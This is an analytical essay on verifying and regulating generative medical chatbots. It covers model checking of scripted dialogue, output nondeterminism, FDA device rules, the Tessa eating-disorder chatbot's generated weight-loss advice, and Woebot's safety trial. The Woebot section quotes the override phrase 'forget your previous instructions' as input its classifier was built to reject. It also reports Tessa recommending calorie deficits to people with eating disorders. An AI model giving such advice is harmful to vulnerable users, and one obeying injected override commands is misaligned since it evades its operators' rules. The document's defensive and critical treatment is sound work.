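# Certifying generative language agents in place of scripted medical dialogue

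## What scripted dialogue lets a tester prove, and what generation removes

Health chatbots are programs that question, advise or coach patients in text or speech. For most of their history they were scripted dialogue systems, in which people wrote every reply in advance and the rules for choosing the next one. Newer products, called generative agents, compose each reply on the spot using a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some generative agents also choose actions, such as ordering a prescription renewal.

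Regulators wrote most of their rules for medical software with fixed programs in mind. Those rules require makers to provide evidence from both verification, which checks that the software meets its written specification, and validation, which checks that the finished product does what its users need in its intended use. Scripted dialogue is unusually easy to verify, and much of the difficulty with generative agents arises because they are harder to verify.

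### A script as a graph

A scripted dialogue can be drawn as a graph of boxes joined by arrows. Each box is a state in which the program shows one prewritten text, usually ending with a question. Each possible answer is an arrow to another state. A few states end the dialogue with advice such as "see a pharmacist", "book an appointment" or "call an ambulance".

A hypothetical cough checker that asks twelve yes-or-no questions has at most 2¹² = 4,096 paths from greeting to advice, and fewer if some answers end the conversation early. A test program that runs one path per second can cover them all in under 70 minutes.

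The replies are the easiest part to check. There may be sixty of them, and once a clinician has read and signed them off, patients can receive no others. To prove that every conversation ends, the tester searches the dialogue graph for loops and for answers that lead nowhere. If there are none, every path reaches an end. The tester can also use the graph to check escalation. If coughing blood is a red flag, an answer that suggests an emergency, the tester follows every path from "yes, I cough blood" and confirms that each one reaches the instruction to get urgent care. Tests are also repeatable, because the same twelve answers always give the same transcript. A developer can therefore replay a complaint, fix the fault and rerun all 4,096 paths to check that nothing else changed.

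Thirty questions already give about a billion paths, too many to go through one by one. But the graph has grown by only eighteen boxes, and the tester can search the graph itself for loops and missed escalations. Rules that depend on earlier answers make this harder, because the tester must then track the stored answers as well as the current box. Model checking builds on this kind of search. A model checker is a program that explores every state a finite model can reach and either confirms a stated property or prints a counterexample, a sequence of steps that violates the property.

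### A guideline checked by machine

In *Verification of medical guidelines by model checking* (2006), Bäumler, Balser and colleagues at the University of Augsburg applied model checking to the American Academy of Pediatrics' ten-page guideline on jaundice in healthy newborns. The guideline addresses clinicians rather than patients, but like a script it sets out what to check, what to do next, and when to do something else. They rewrote it as a hierarchy of about 40 plans, each with conditions for starting, finishing and aborting, and translated the result into 3,000 lines of input for a model checker. They assumed nothing about the baby and let the level of bilirubin, the pigment behind jaundice, change arbitrarily from step to step, so a pass also covers patients nobody had thought of.

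The checker tested about 400 properties in three and a half hours on a 3 GHz Pentium. About 360 were structural, requiring that every plan can start and eventually terminates, and that no condition is redundant. The other 40 were medical, and the team took them from the plans' stated intentions. For example, intensive phototherapy (treatment with light) should lower bilirubin within four to six hours, and if it doesn't, the plan should abort. The checker found a case in which bilirubin did not fall in that time but the plan continued, because its abort condition was too weak. Bäumler and colleagues attributed the gap to the people who turned the guideline into a computer model, who had overlooked this case. They found many similar cases.

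The proof applies to a simplified model. To keep the number of states finite, the team dropped real time and let each timed condition come out true or false at random. That creates sequences no real baby could show, so a person has to sort the genuine counterexamples from the spurious ones. But if one of the medical properties holds in the simplified model, it also holds in the full one.

Guo, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Formalism for Supporting the Development of Verifiably Safe Medical Guidelines with Statecharts*, tested their checker on a planted error. Their model of a simplified cardiac arrest treatment allowed an injection of epinephrine only if urine flow exceeded 12 mL/s, and both safety properties passed. When they lowered the threshold inside the model to 10, the epinephrine property failed, while the other, about the defibrillator, still held. *An ontology-based chatbot for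 crises management* (2020) describes a coronavirus chatbot whose developers also ran its state machine through a model checker.

### What the proofs never covered

All of this concerns what happens after the program has the patient's answer. Buttons marked "yes" and "no" make that answer clear, but many scripted systems let patients type instead and relied on a statistical classifier to match each message to one of the answers the script expected. For example, the classifier had to turn "I can't keep anything down" into "vomiting: yes". If it got this wrong, the patient would follow a path meant for someone with a different answer. Searching the graph can't detect this error, because the path and its replies are all approved.

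*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a verified system can depend on a language model's reading of the conversation. The team built a guardrail, a check on what enters or leaves a language model, for mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology decided on four rules, such as requiring any reply to someone in crisis to include a crisis line. The rules use sixteen facts about the conversation. A solver proved seven theorems about the rules, and a separate program checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. This verification is thorough, but a language model supplies fifteen of the sixteen facts by reading the conversation.

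The team later revised the rules and the wording of the prompt that extracts the facts. On 500 test conversations not used in the revision, the share of replies that the guardrail blocked rose from 6% to 16%. When the researchers applied the new rules to the old facts, only one of the 500 outcomes changed. Nearly all of the increase came from the change in how the facts were extracted, so no proof about the rules could have revealed it.

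An approved reply can also be wrong for the person who gets it. "Drink plenty of fluids" is sound advice for most people with a fever but bad advice for a patient with heart failure whose doctor has restricted fluids. If the script never asks about heart failure, all 4,096 paths still pass, because the tester proves only that the script does what somebody wrote down. Verification has succeeded but validation has failed, and discovering that takes evidence from real patients or a clinician who happens to think of the case.

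### What generation takes away

When a language model writes the replies instead, it builds each message one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. A 50-token message, which is two or three sentences long, therefore has 50,000⁵⁰ possible forms, or about 10²³⁵. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens make sense at each position, 10⁵⁰ messages remain, far too many for clinicians to review and approve.

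So composing text removes the approval of every reply. By itself it removes little else. If a script still decides which question comes next and the model merely rewords it, the proofs about endings and escalation survive as statements about the order of steps. (Whether the reworded question still asks the same thing is a new worry.)

Those proofs are no longer possible when the model also decides what to do next. The tester then has no arrows to follow and often no exact property to check. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on validating AI agents, gives "escalate appropriately" as an example of a goal that depends on context and unfolds over time, whereas classical testing assumes that someone can state the required output for a given input. The invented cough checker never had this problem, because its designers had decided in advance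 that blood meant urgent care. An agent that talks to a patient for twenty minutes may have to weigh a hint in the third message against a denial in the fifteenth.

Developers can put the graph back around the model. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) models a medical consultation as nine states, among them COLLECT, DIAGNOSE, PRESCRIBE and REVIEW, and the software rejects any move the graph does not allow. One of its rules reads

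□(PRESCRIBE ⇒ ◇(REVIEW ∨ ABORTED))

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually": whenever a consultation enters the prescribing state, it must later reach review or abort. Rejecting illegal moves cannot secure this alone, since a consultation might sit in PRESCRIBE forever, so the design adds timeouts. With nine states a model checker could in principle confirm the rule, a step that *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* leaves to future work.

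A consultation leaves DIAGNOSE when a confidence score reaches 0.7, but nothing in the graph ensures that a confident diagnosis is correct. This is the same problem as with the classifier, at a point in the conversation where an error matters more. *RV4Chatbot* (2024) takes a looser approach and monitors each conversation against stated properties while it runs, which can catch a violation when it happens but cannot show beforehand that none will occur.

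Testers can only sample the words a generative agent produces, and a sample with no failures supports only a statistical bound on how often the product fails. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, similarly wrote that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, whose range of inputs and outputs may be too large to test in the traditional way (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

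### Unchanging, repeatable, bounded

Exact repetition needs more care because people use words like "fixed", "locked" and "deterministic" for three different properties: the model does not change, the same input gives the same output, and the set of outputs is bounded, meaning people could in practice read all of it before release.

The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's digital health advisers, combines two of these properties in its glossary, which defines a "locked model" as one that gives the same output for the same input and does not change with use. Combining them caused few problems for the older programs that policy was concerned with, but a model can easily have one property without the other.

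| System | Model does not change | Same input, same output | Outputs bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script with fixed rules | yes | yes | yes |
| Script that picks at random among three approved greetings | yes | no | yes |
| Classifier that selects approved replies and gets weekly retraining | no | only between retrainings | yes |
| Language model with frozen weights, ordinary server | yes | no | no |
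| The same language model, server set up for exact repetition | yes | yes | no |

Freezing a model means that nobody updates its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A maker who truthfully says its language model is frozen has claimed only the first property. The same FDA briefing acknowledges that makers may intend generative products to give varying outputs for the same input.

### Why output varies at temperature zero

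Part of the variation is deliberate. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable token, so one would expect the same text every time.

In practice, a model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave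 Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A model computes its answer from an enormous number of such sums. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of the batch. So the last digits of one patient's calculation depend on how many other people are using the service. This usually doesn't change the answer. But when two tokens are almost tied, the last digits decide which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

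Thinking Machines Lab found that in ordinary text generation, the same batch gives the same result every time. Results vary because the batch varies, not because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, as is commonly thought. Many developers try fixing the seed of the random number generator, but this does not help here. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the deliberate randomness of sampling and leaves the numerical effects alone. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors also changes responses, most of all in models that write out long chains of reasoning, where a small early difference can grow. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the numerical shifts are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for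 those between 0.2 and 0.8.

The fix is to force the same order of addition whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. It also makes the model slower. In a separate timing test, a job that took 26 seconds on the default setup took 42 on the improved version of the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for serving models, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt the method. A maker can therefore get repeatable output if it runs its own model, but if it rents one from another company, it depends on that company to offer repeatability.

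The problem is easy to overrate. When Lyu and colleagues had a language model judge 294 conversations three times, always choosing the most probable token, none of its verdicts changed. At temperature 0.7, the final outcome flipped in 30 of the 294. A short verdict has fewer points where two tokens can be almost equally probable than a thousand-token biography does.

Exact repetition is useful because it lets a developer replay a failure, but it doesn't show how the model will answer the same question with a comma moved. That is a different input to the model and may get a different answer. The cough checker's tester could cover every possible input, but a language model has too many for that, so even if the model is perfectly repeatable, its tester has reproducible results for only a few thousand of them.

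### When software is a medical device

The product's purpose determines whether any regulator asks for this evidence. Under US law, software can be a medical device if it is meant to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The maker states the product's intended use, meaning what it is for and for whom, but the FDA may also infer it from the product's design and how the maker sells it. The definition excludes software for clinic administration and software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software that meets the definition, a practice known as enforcement discretion.

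If nobody can list what a product may output, it is also hard to determine where its intended use ends, and so which rules apply to it. The FDA briefing describes a hypothetical app that looks up reported interactions between a herb and a drug. The agency would generally leave a conventional version alone. Without enough control, a generative version with the same stated purpose might direct the patient to a different combination of herb and drug, which is a new function.

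The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most of those that need review before sale take one of three routes:

- A 510(k) notification is for a device of low to moderate risk that resembles one already legally on the market. Success is called clearance.
- A De Novo request is for a device of low to moderate risk with no such predecessor.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk devices.

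"Authorization" covers all three outcomes. In certification, by contrast, an independent body confirms that a product, or the maker's way of working, meets a standard or a legal requirement. European device law relies heavily on certification, while the FDA itself clears or approves devices and does not certify them.

Change control is the procedure by which a maker proposes, assesses, tests, approves and records a change before release. This is easy for a script, because comparing the old and new files shows every altered sentence, and testers can rerun every path overnight. A generative product often rests on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company built and may run. A change to that model can alter the product even if the device maker does nothing. The FDA briefing cites the agency's older guidance that a manufacturer using off-the-shelf software generally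 gives up control of the software's life cycle but remains responsible for the device's safety.

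## Tessa: a scripted chatbot given generative answers

University researchers wrote Tessa, a scripted chatbot, to help prevent eating disorders. The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a charity, put it on its website in February 2022, and a software company called Cass, formerly X2AI, ran it. An upgrade by Cass in 2022 made Tessa partly generative, and NEDA says nobody told it about the change. In May 2023 Tessa gave weight-loss advice to people who asked about eating disorders, and NEDA took the chatbot down.

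### The scripted program

Tessa delivered a version of Student Bodies, an online course that uses cognitive behavioral therapy. The course had worked better with human moderators, but MDedge reported that they spent over 45 minutes with participants, too long for a service meant to reach many people. NEDA funded the team from 2018, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?*. The researchers rewrote the course as Body Positive, which had an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing. Tessa started the conversations in a fixed order, and users were supposed to do two a week.

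The researchers wrote these conversations, but Cass's platform added its own functions. One module referred users to a crisis hotline when it detected phrases such as "hurting myself", and another reacted to swearing. A proprietary algorithm also sorted users' messages into positive, negative and unsure so that Tessa could pick a fitting reply. For this reason, Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, dispute that Tessa was ever truly rule-based, although people had written all of its replies.

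### The randomized trial

*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a trial with 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, whose average age was 21. The researchers randomly assigned 352 of them to Tessa and 348 to a waiting list, and followed both groups for six months.

| Outcome, Tessa against waiting list | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | lower (d = −0.20) | lower (d = −0.19) |
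| Belief in thinness as an ideal | no difference | no difference |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | lower (d = −0.29) | no significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | no difference | no difference |
| Odds of remaining without an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high | 2.13 times as high |

Here d is the gap between the groups in standard deviations. At 0.2, a randomly chosen woman from the Tessa group would do better than a randomly chosen woman from the waiting list about 56% of the time, and 50% would mean no effect. The result on new eating disorders is more impressive but imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval at six months of 1.26 to 3.59.

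A waiting list is also an easy comparison to beat. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia who sits on NEDA's research advisory council, told MDedge that the design was "very preliminary" and couldn't show how Tessa compared with other interventions. Still, the study provided more evidence than most wellness chatbots have, and it tested a program whose replies the researchers could list.

### Bad replies in the script

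Some of Tessa's prewritten replies were bad. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reviewed conversations from September 2019 to May 2020, which contained 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and the reply invited the user to "pat yourself on the back for doing this hard work". When Tessa asked when users had felt best about their bodies, one answered "When I was underweight and could see my bones", and the reply began "It is awesome that you can recognize a moment when you felt confident". The researchers had written both replies for the answers they expected.

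The crisis module was also triggered by mistake. When a user wrote that negative body talk was "only hurting myself", the chatbot asked about suicide and then looped for ten more lines, and the user never came back.

The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. The reply to "Don't eat" became a thank-you for thinking about the question, though Chan and colleagues concede that this still doesn't address the plan not to eat. After March 10, 2020, they found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments. An earlier version of the paper, *Challenges in Designing an Eating Disorders Prevention Chatbot*, found no evidence that the repairs improved users' outcomes. But repairs to a script can be permanent, because no user can receive a sentence that the team has deleted.

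The most common problem was that Tessa couldn't handle unexpected comments. When users asked questions of their own, it often replied that it had no answer yet and steered them back to the course.

### The upgrade and the withdrawal

According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass founder Michiel Rauws said that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 gave Tessa an "enhanced question and answer feature" that used generative AI. Judging by its name, the feature answered questions that the script could not.

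In October 2022, Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, complained to NEDA and sent screenshots in which Tessa recommended fruit over "an unhealthy snack like a bag of chips". The wording soon disappeared. Rauws says it was part of the scripted text, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who helped lead the research team, denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that broke its guidelines, and that Cass dealt with it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, says she doesn't know which incident he means.

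Then NEDA closed its human-staffed helpline, and news coverage led people to Tessa. More than 5,000 people had used it in the previous 15 months. Over the Memorial Day weekend in May 2023 it received 28,000 messages, Thompson said in Jordan News' *A wellness chatbot is offline after its ‘harmful’ on weight loss*. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a calorie limit. Alexis Conason, a psychologist, told Tessa that she had an eating disorder and hated her body, and it still recommended a "safe daily calorie deficit". NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent NEDA her screenshots.

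This advice is common in health magazines and harmless to most people, but a focus on losing weight makes an eating disorder worse. The answers might well have passed a general check for medical accuracy.

Rauws said that the feature drew on authoritative sources, kept to set topics, added disclaimers, and broke its guidelines only 0.1% of the time. At that rate, 28 answers would have broken the guidelines if the feature had answered all 28,000 messages that weekend. Such errors cluster around questions about weight and food, which people with eating disorders are likely to ask, so the average is a poor guide to a particular user's risk.

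### Two accounts of the change

Thompson told Michigan Public that nobody had informed NEDA of the changes and that NEDA "would not have approved them". She adds in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that NEDA thought Tessa was still running on the original closed system. Rauws says the change was part of NEDA's contract and that Cass kept to its terms.

Both could be telling the truth. A contract can allow upgrades in general terms without requiring the vendor to announce each one, and a customer who signed it may not expect an upgrade to replace prewritten answers with generated ones. Either way, the people responsible for Tessa's content did not know what kind of product they were offering. An unannounced change by a vendor, or an update by a foundation-model company, can cause this failure even when the new component works as intended.

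### Why the trial no longer applied

The trial had tested a program in which every reply was prewritten. The upgrade may have left the eight conversations unchanged, in which case the trial still provided some evidence about them. It provided no evidence about the answers that the new feature composed, because no participant had received one. Sharp and colleagues note more generally that nobody can assume that results for a rule-based chatbot apply to an AI one, or that results for an AI chatbot still hold after a software upgrade.

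The users had also changed. Body Positive was for women at risk of an eating disorder, and the study team turned away people who screened positive for one. But on NEDA's public website, someone like Conason's hypothetical patient could type a question.

The trial validated the scripted version of Tessa, and the advice that led to the 2023 suspension was not in that script. Later writers have missed this distinction. *All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on AI in eating disorder care, presents the suspension as proof that AI models can have flaws despite "validation through randomized controlled trials".

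### Ordinary change control, step by step

The following account is counterfactual. Cass may have used its own procedure, and nobody can be sure what a different one would have revealed. But ordinary change control is old and simple, so what each step would have required is fairly clear.

The first step is a change request, a short document that describes what will change and why. For Tessa, an honest request would have included a sentence like "when a user asks a question outside the script, a language model will now write the answer". Anyone at NEDA who read that sentence would have known that Tessa would no longer be a closed system. They could not have learned this from the phrase "systems upgrade".

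The next step is an impact assessment, which identifies the earlier evidence and promises that depend on the part being changed. The main promise about Tessa was that every reply came from a script. Adding generative answers would break that promise, and an assessor could see this before anyone ran the software. The trial and the transcript reviews would then no longer cover the whole product.

The assessor would also ask who the users are. According to The Wall Street Journal, Cass rolled out its AI component across its chatbots, including Tessa, so one change reached clients with very different needs. *Using Psychological Artificial Intelligence (Tess) to Relieve Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* mentions that a US health system adapted the company's main chatbot, Tess, to support weight management in adolescents with symptoms of prediabetes. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot for Depression*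 lists a prewritten Tess module with eating tips. There is no evidence that the weight-management content or the eating tips reached Tessa, but they illustrate why each client needs its own assessment, since dietary advice that suits one group can be dangerous for another.

A regression test reruns old tests to check that a change has not broken anything that used to work. The researchers had learned the need for this in January 2020, when they added a reminder for users who hadn't entered an ID and some users could afterwards no longer unsubscribe. In 2022, however, the chatbot might have passed a plain regression test, because the test would have replayed the eight conversations, which were unchanged, and the fault was in answers that had not existed before.

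So the testers would have needed new questions, and the researchers already had 52,129 real comments to draw on. Random sampling would have been a weak method. If one answer in a thousand is bad, 300 random questions have only about a 26% chance of producing one, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. A clinician would probably have found a bad answer faster by typing what patients say about food and weight, as Maxwell and Conason did.

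The fourth step is approval by the responsible party. Thompson says NEDA would have refused. That claim was made in hindsight, but it is consistent with Fitzsimmons-Craft's reason for scripting everything, which was that AI "isn't ready for this population". It was less clear who the responsible party was, because NEDA offered Tessa, the researchers had written it and Cass operated it. For a regulated device, the responsible party would have been the manufacturer, and the medical software standard IEC 62304 sets formal duties for parts that come from other companies.

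The release record comes last and gives a version number, a date and a list of what changed. It would have come too late to prevent the change, but it could have settled the dispute over the snack advice, because anyone could have checked whether the sentence was on the list of approved replies. If Rauws is right that the sentence was scripted, then users received text that the researchers say they did not write and that generative AI did not produce.

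The impact assessment would probably have exposed the problem first, and the approval step would have stopped it. Neither needs special techniques for testing language models, but both need the vendor to file the request. The researchers could not have made up for a missing request by carefully controlling their own edits. They already tracked each change and reviewed transcripts every month, which took at most 60 hours of reading over six months. Chan and colleagues even advised continuing the reviews after a program is final, in case a later change introduces new faults.

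### Whether Tessa was a medical device

There is no sign that the FDA ever reviewed Tessa or ruled on whether it was a device. It looks like one under the legal definition, which covers products intended for the "prevention of disease", because both the researchers and NEDA described Tessa as a prevention tool. But NEDA also promoted it on Instagram as "a wellness chatbot" that taught coping skills, which sounds more like the healthy-lifestyle software the law excludes. *The health risks of generative AI-based wellness apps* (De Freitas and Cohen, 2024) places such chatbots in a regulatory "gray area".

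Even if Tessa had been classed as a medical device, the FDA might not have reviewed it. During the COVID-19 emergency, which ended in May 2023, the agency relaxed its rules for several kinds of digital mental health product. Goodwin's *FDA’s COVID-19 Enforcement Policy for Digital Health Devices for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* (2020) lists some computerized behavioral therapy devices and low-risk mental health wellness products among them. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) says that most commercially available mental health apps are consumer wellness products that the agency has not reviewed, and that none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorized was for mental health.

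The line between wellness and medicine is also poorly suited to Tessa's failure. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), which replaced the 2019 guidance in force while Tessa was online, says that a claim to treat an eating disorder takes a product out of the wellness category, but a claim to "assist with weight loss goals" does not if the product is low risk. The advice that made Tessa dangerous to its users is therefore an ordinary wellness function for the general public.

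No regulator was involved, so Cass's duty to ask before changing Tessa rested mainly on its contract with NEDA, which received the service for free.

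## Woebot: a randomized trial of scripted against generated replies

Tessa's trial covered only its script, so it gave no evidence about the generated answers that came later. Woebot Health, which ran the therapy chatbot Woebot, tested generated replies before offering them to the public. In October 2023 it randomly assigned 160 adults to a scripted version of Woebot or to one in which a language model wrote the replies. Reviewers later read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the safety rules. This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of safety than "no failures" suggests.

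Woebot started on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and led users through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to notice and rewrite distorted negative thoughts. Woebot Health says its writers, working with clinical experts, wrote all the text in the public product. As in many scripted systems, a classifier interpreted what users typed.

### Two versions of one app

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. Both groups used a cut-down version of Woebot for two weeks. It asked how they felt and what was wrong, then offered an exercise for challenging negative thoughts or, if they felt good, a gratitude journal. The generative version used OpenAI's text-davinci-003, hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, and another OpenAI model, text-curie-001,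 for the journal. Of the 160 participants, 81 got this version and 79 got the scripted one. Woebot's maker excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or was having suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent.

The trial was double-blind, in that neither the participants nor the statistician knew who had which version. When participants were asked to guess, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the scripted group were right. So about two thirds of each group thought they had the generative version, and people apparently couldn't tell the two apart.

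### The path of a message

In both versions of the app, a classifier first checked each participant's message for a clear intention to harm oneself or others, or a recent act of that kind. If it found either, the app offered a list of helplines and did not send the message to a language model.

A second classifier decided whether the message was on topic. Woebot Health had trained it on labeled answers from internal testing to accept a request for help or a typo such as "maybr" but reject gibberish and commands such as "forget your previous instructions". The app steered people who wrote off-topic messages back to the question.

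The software then put the message into a structured prompt, partly to stop users from inserting their own instructions. The prompt also included rules against diagnosing, giving medical advice, using offensive language even when repeating the user's words, and answering off-topic questions. If the model couldn't answer, it was to apologize and repeat its request.

Microsoft's content filter screened the prompt and the model's reply for content such as hate and self-harm. Finally, Woebot Health's own software checked that the reply had the required format and contained no banned words.

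These layers offer very different levels of assurance. The last check follows fixed rules, so a tester can prove that it blocks every reply containing a banned word. The classifiers are statistical and will miss some messages. The rules in the prompt are instructions that a model usually, but not always, follows. Apart from the banned list, no check on the model's replies screened for a diagnosis or medical advice, so the ban on both depended mostly on the model following its prompt.

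Before the trial, testers tried the system by playing 42 invented users. Each had a name, age, gender identity, mental health history, life situation and current mood, plus three negative thoughts to bring to the exercise. The testers saw no violations. Campellone and colleagues don't mention any persona designed to provoke a violation, although Tessa's critics found its bad answers by trying to provoke them.

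### What the trial found

After the trial, two members of the study team read each generated reply, and the principal investigator settled disagreements. They found that none of the 2,207 replies gave advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question, so all of them passed.

The reviewers also disliked four replies that broke none of these rules. Three came from one session, in which the model switched to Spanish after a user typed "bien". The fourth was to a user who said only that they were "hungover". The model replied that this often comes from drinking too much, which "can mean having a good time and creating memories". Elsewhere in the paper, the team calls the Spanish replies a "guardrail break". Counting them as failures would change the result from zero to three replies in 2,207, or one person in 81.

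| Measure | Generative version | Scripted version |
|---|---|---|
| Problems correctly reflected back | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Satisfaction at the end, out of 32 | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot at the end, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average days of use | 10 | 9 |
| Average sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| Average conversational exchanges | 267 | 342 |

The most striking result is in the first row. Reviewers counted how often users agreed when Woebot summarized their problem and asked whether it had understood. The scripted version's summaries were wrong almost a third of the time, and the generative version's were wrong far less often. Searching a dialogue graph can't detect such errors.

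The trial was too small to test differences between the groups statistically, and Campellone and colleagues give only descriptive figures. This matters for satisfaction, where the groups were close, but much less for the 29-point gap in understanding. Even if each participant counted only once, that gap would be more than five standard errors, far larger than chance would produce.

The value of the 98% figure is less clear. In the published example, a user says the day was stressful and that they are depressed. The model answers that the stress of the day seems to have left them feeling down, and the user replies "pretty much". People readily agree with a paraphrase of what they just said, whereas the scripted version had to fit the problem into a category. The app also had only one exercise for people who felt bad, so understanding the problem better couldn't lead to a better choice of treatment.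 That may be one reason satisfaction didn't rise.

The trial gave no sign that the generative version helped people more. Woebot Health reported in an early summary that symptoms fell in both groups with no difference between them, but that the sample was too small to detect one. The published paper gives no symptom scores.

### What the reviewers did not measure

The four criteria leave out most of what makes a therapeutic reply good or bad. The reviewers did not score whether a reply was clinically sound, reinforced a distorted belief, or overlooked a hint of danger. The "hungover" reply passed, though it would be a poor reply to someone with a drinking problem. One of Tessa's worst scripted replies, which congratulated a user who had typed "Don't eat", would probably have passed too, because it was on topic and polite and contained no diagnosis or medical advice.

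Campellone and colleagues conclude that no safety-related "hallucination" (a confident false statement by a model) occurred. Their four criteria support a narrower conclusion, because a false remark could meet all of them if it was polite and relevant.

The model also never answered the messages that the first classifier flagged. Roughly a fifth of participants wrote at least one. Withholding these messages from the model was sensible, but it means the 2,207 replies contain little evidence about how the model responds to a person in crisis. The paper doesn't report how many messages from people in crisis the classifier missed, which would be the relevant evidence.

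The paper also doesn't report how many replies the output checks blocked, so readers can't tell whether the model almost never produced unacceptable replies or regularly produced ones that the filters caught. The difference would matter to anyone copying the design with a different model. Campellone and colleagues suggest a future study that removes the layers one at a time to see what each contributes.

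All fifteen authors worked for Woebot Health, which also paid for the trial, so the people who judged the replies were colleagues of the people who had built the guardrails. The count may still be right, but outsiders can't check it because the data are confidential.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose that each reply breaks a rule with probability p, and that one failure makes no other more or less likely. The chance that n replies are all clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians set the 95% upper bound at the value of p that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

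(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and explains that drug safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. The 3 is for 95% confidence. Researchers can choose another level with the more general formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, and at 99% the 3 becomes 4.6.

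For 2,207 clean replies, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate, or about one reply in 736. The founder of Cass said that Tessa's generative feature broke its guidelines 0.1% of the time. A system with that failure rate would have an 11% chance of producing 2,207 clean replies. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that Woebot's generative version failed as often as Tessa reportedly did.

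The 42 personas prove even less. If each counts as one trial, the upper bound is about 7%.

The rule also assumes that the reviewers noticed every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harms. If Woebot's reviewers caught only four failures in five, the bound would rise to 0.17%, which is a small correction. Failures that the criteria don't cover are a much bigger problem, because no number of replies that pass review can put an upper bound on their rate.

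### Replies from the same person

The assumption that replies are independent is doubtful, because the trial produced about 27 generated replies per person and a person's messages resemble each other. Someone who writes in an unusual way, or has a problem the designers did not foresee, may trigger the same fault repeatedly while everyone else sees none. For example, three of the four undesired replies in the trial went to one user in one session.

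Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of replies by 1 + (m − 1)r to get an effective sample size, where m is the number of replies to each person and r is the correlation between replies to the same person.

| Assumption | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Replies are independent (r = 0) | 2,207 | 0.14% |
| Replies to one person are somewhat alike (r = 0.1) | about 610 | 0.5% |
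| A person's replies all fail or all pass (r = 1) | 81 | 3.6% |

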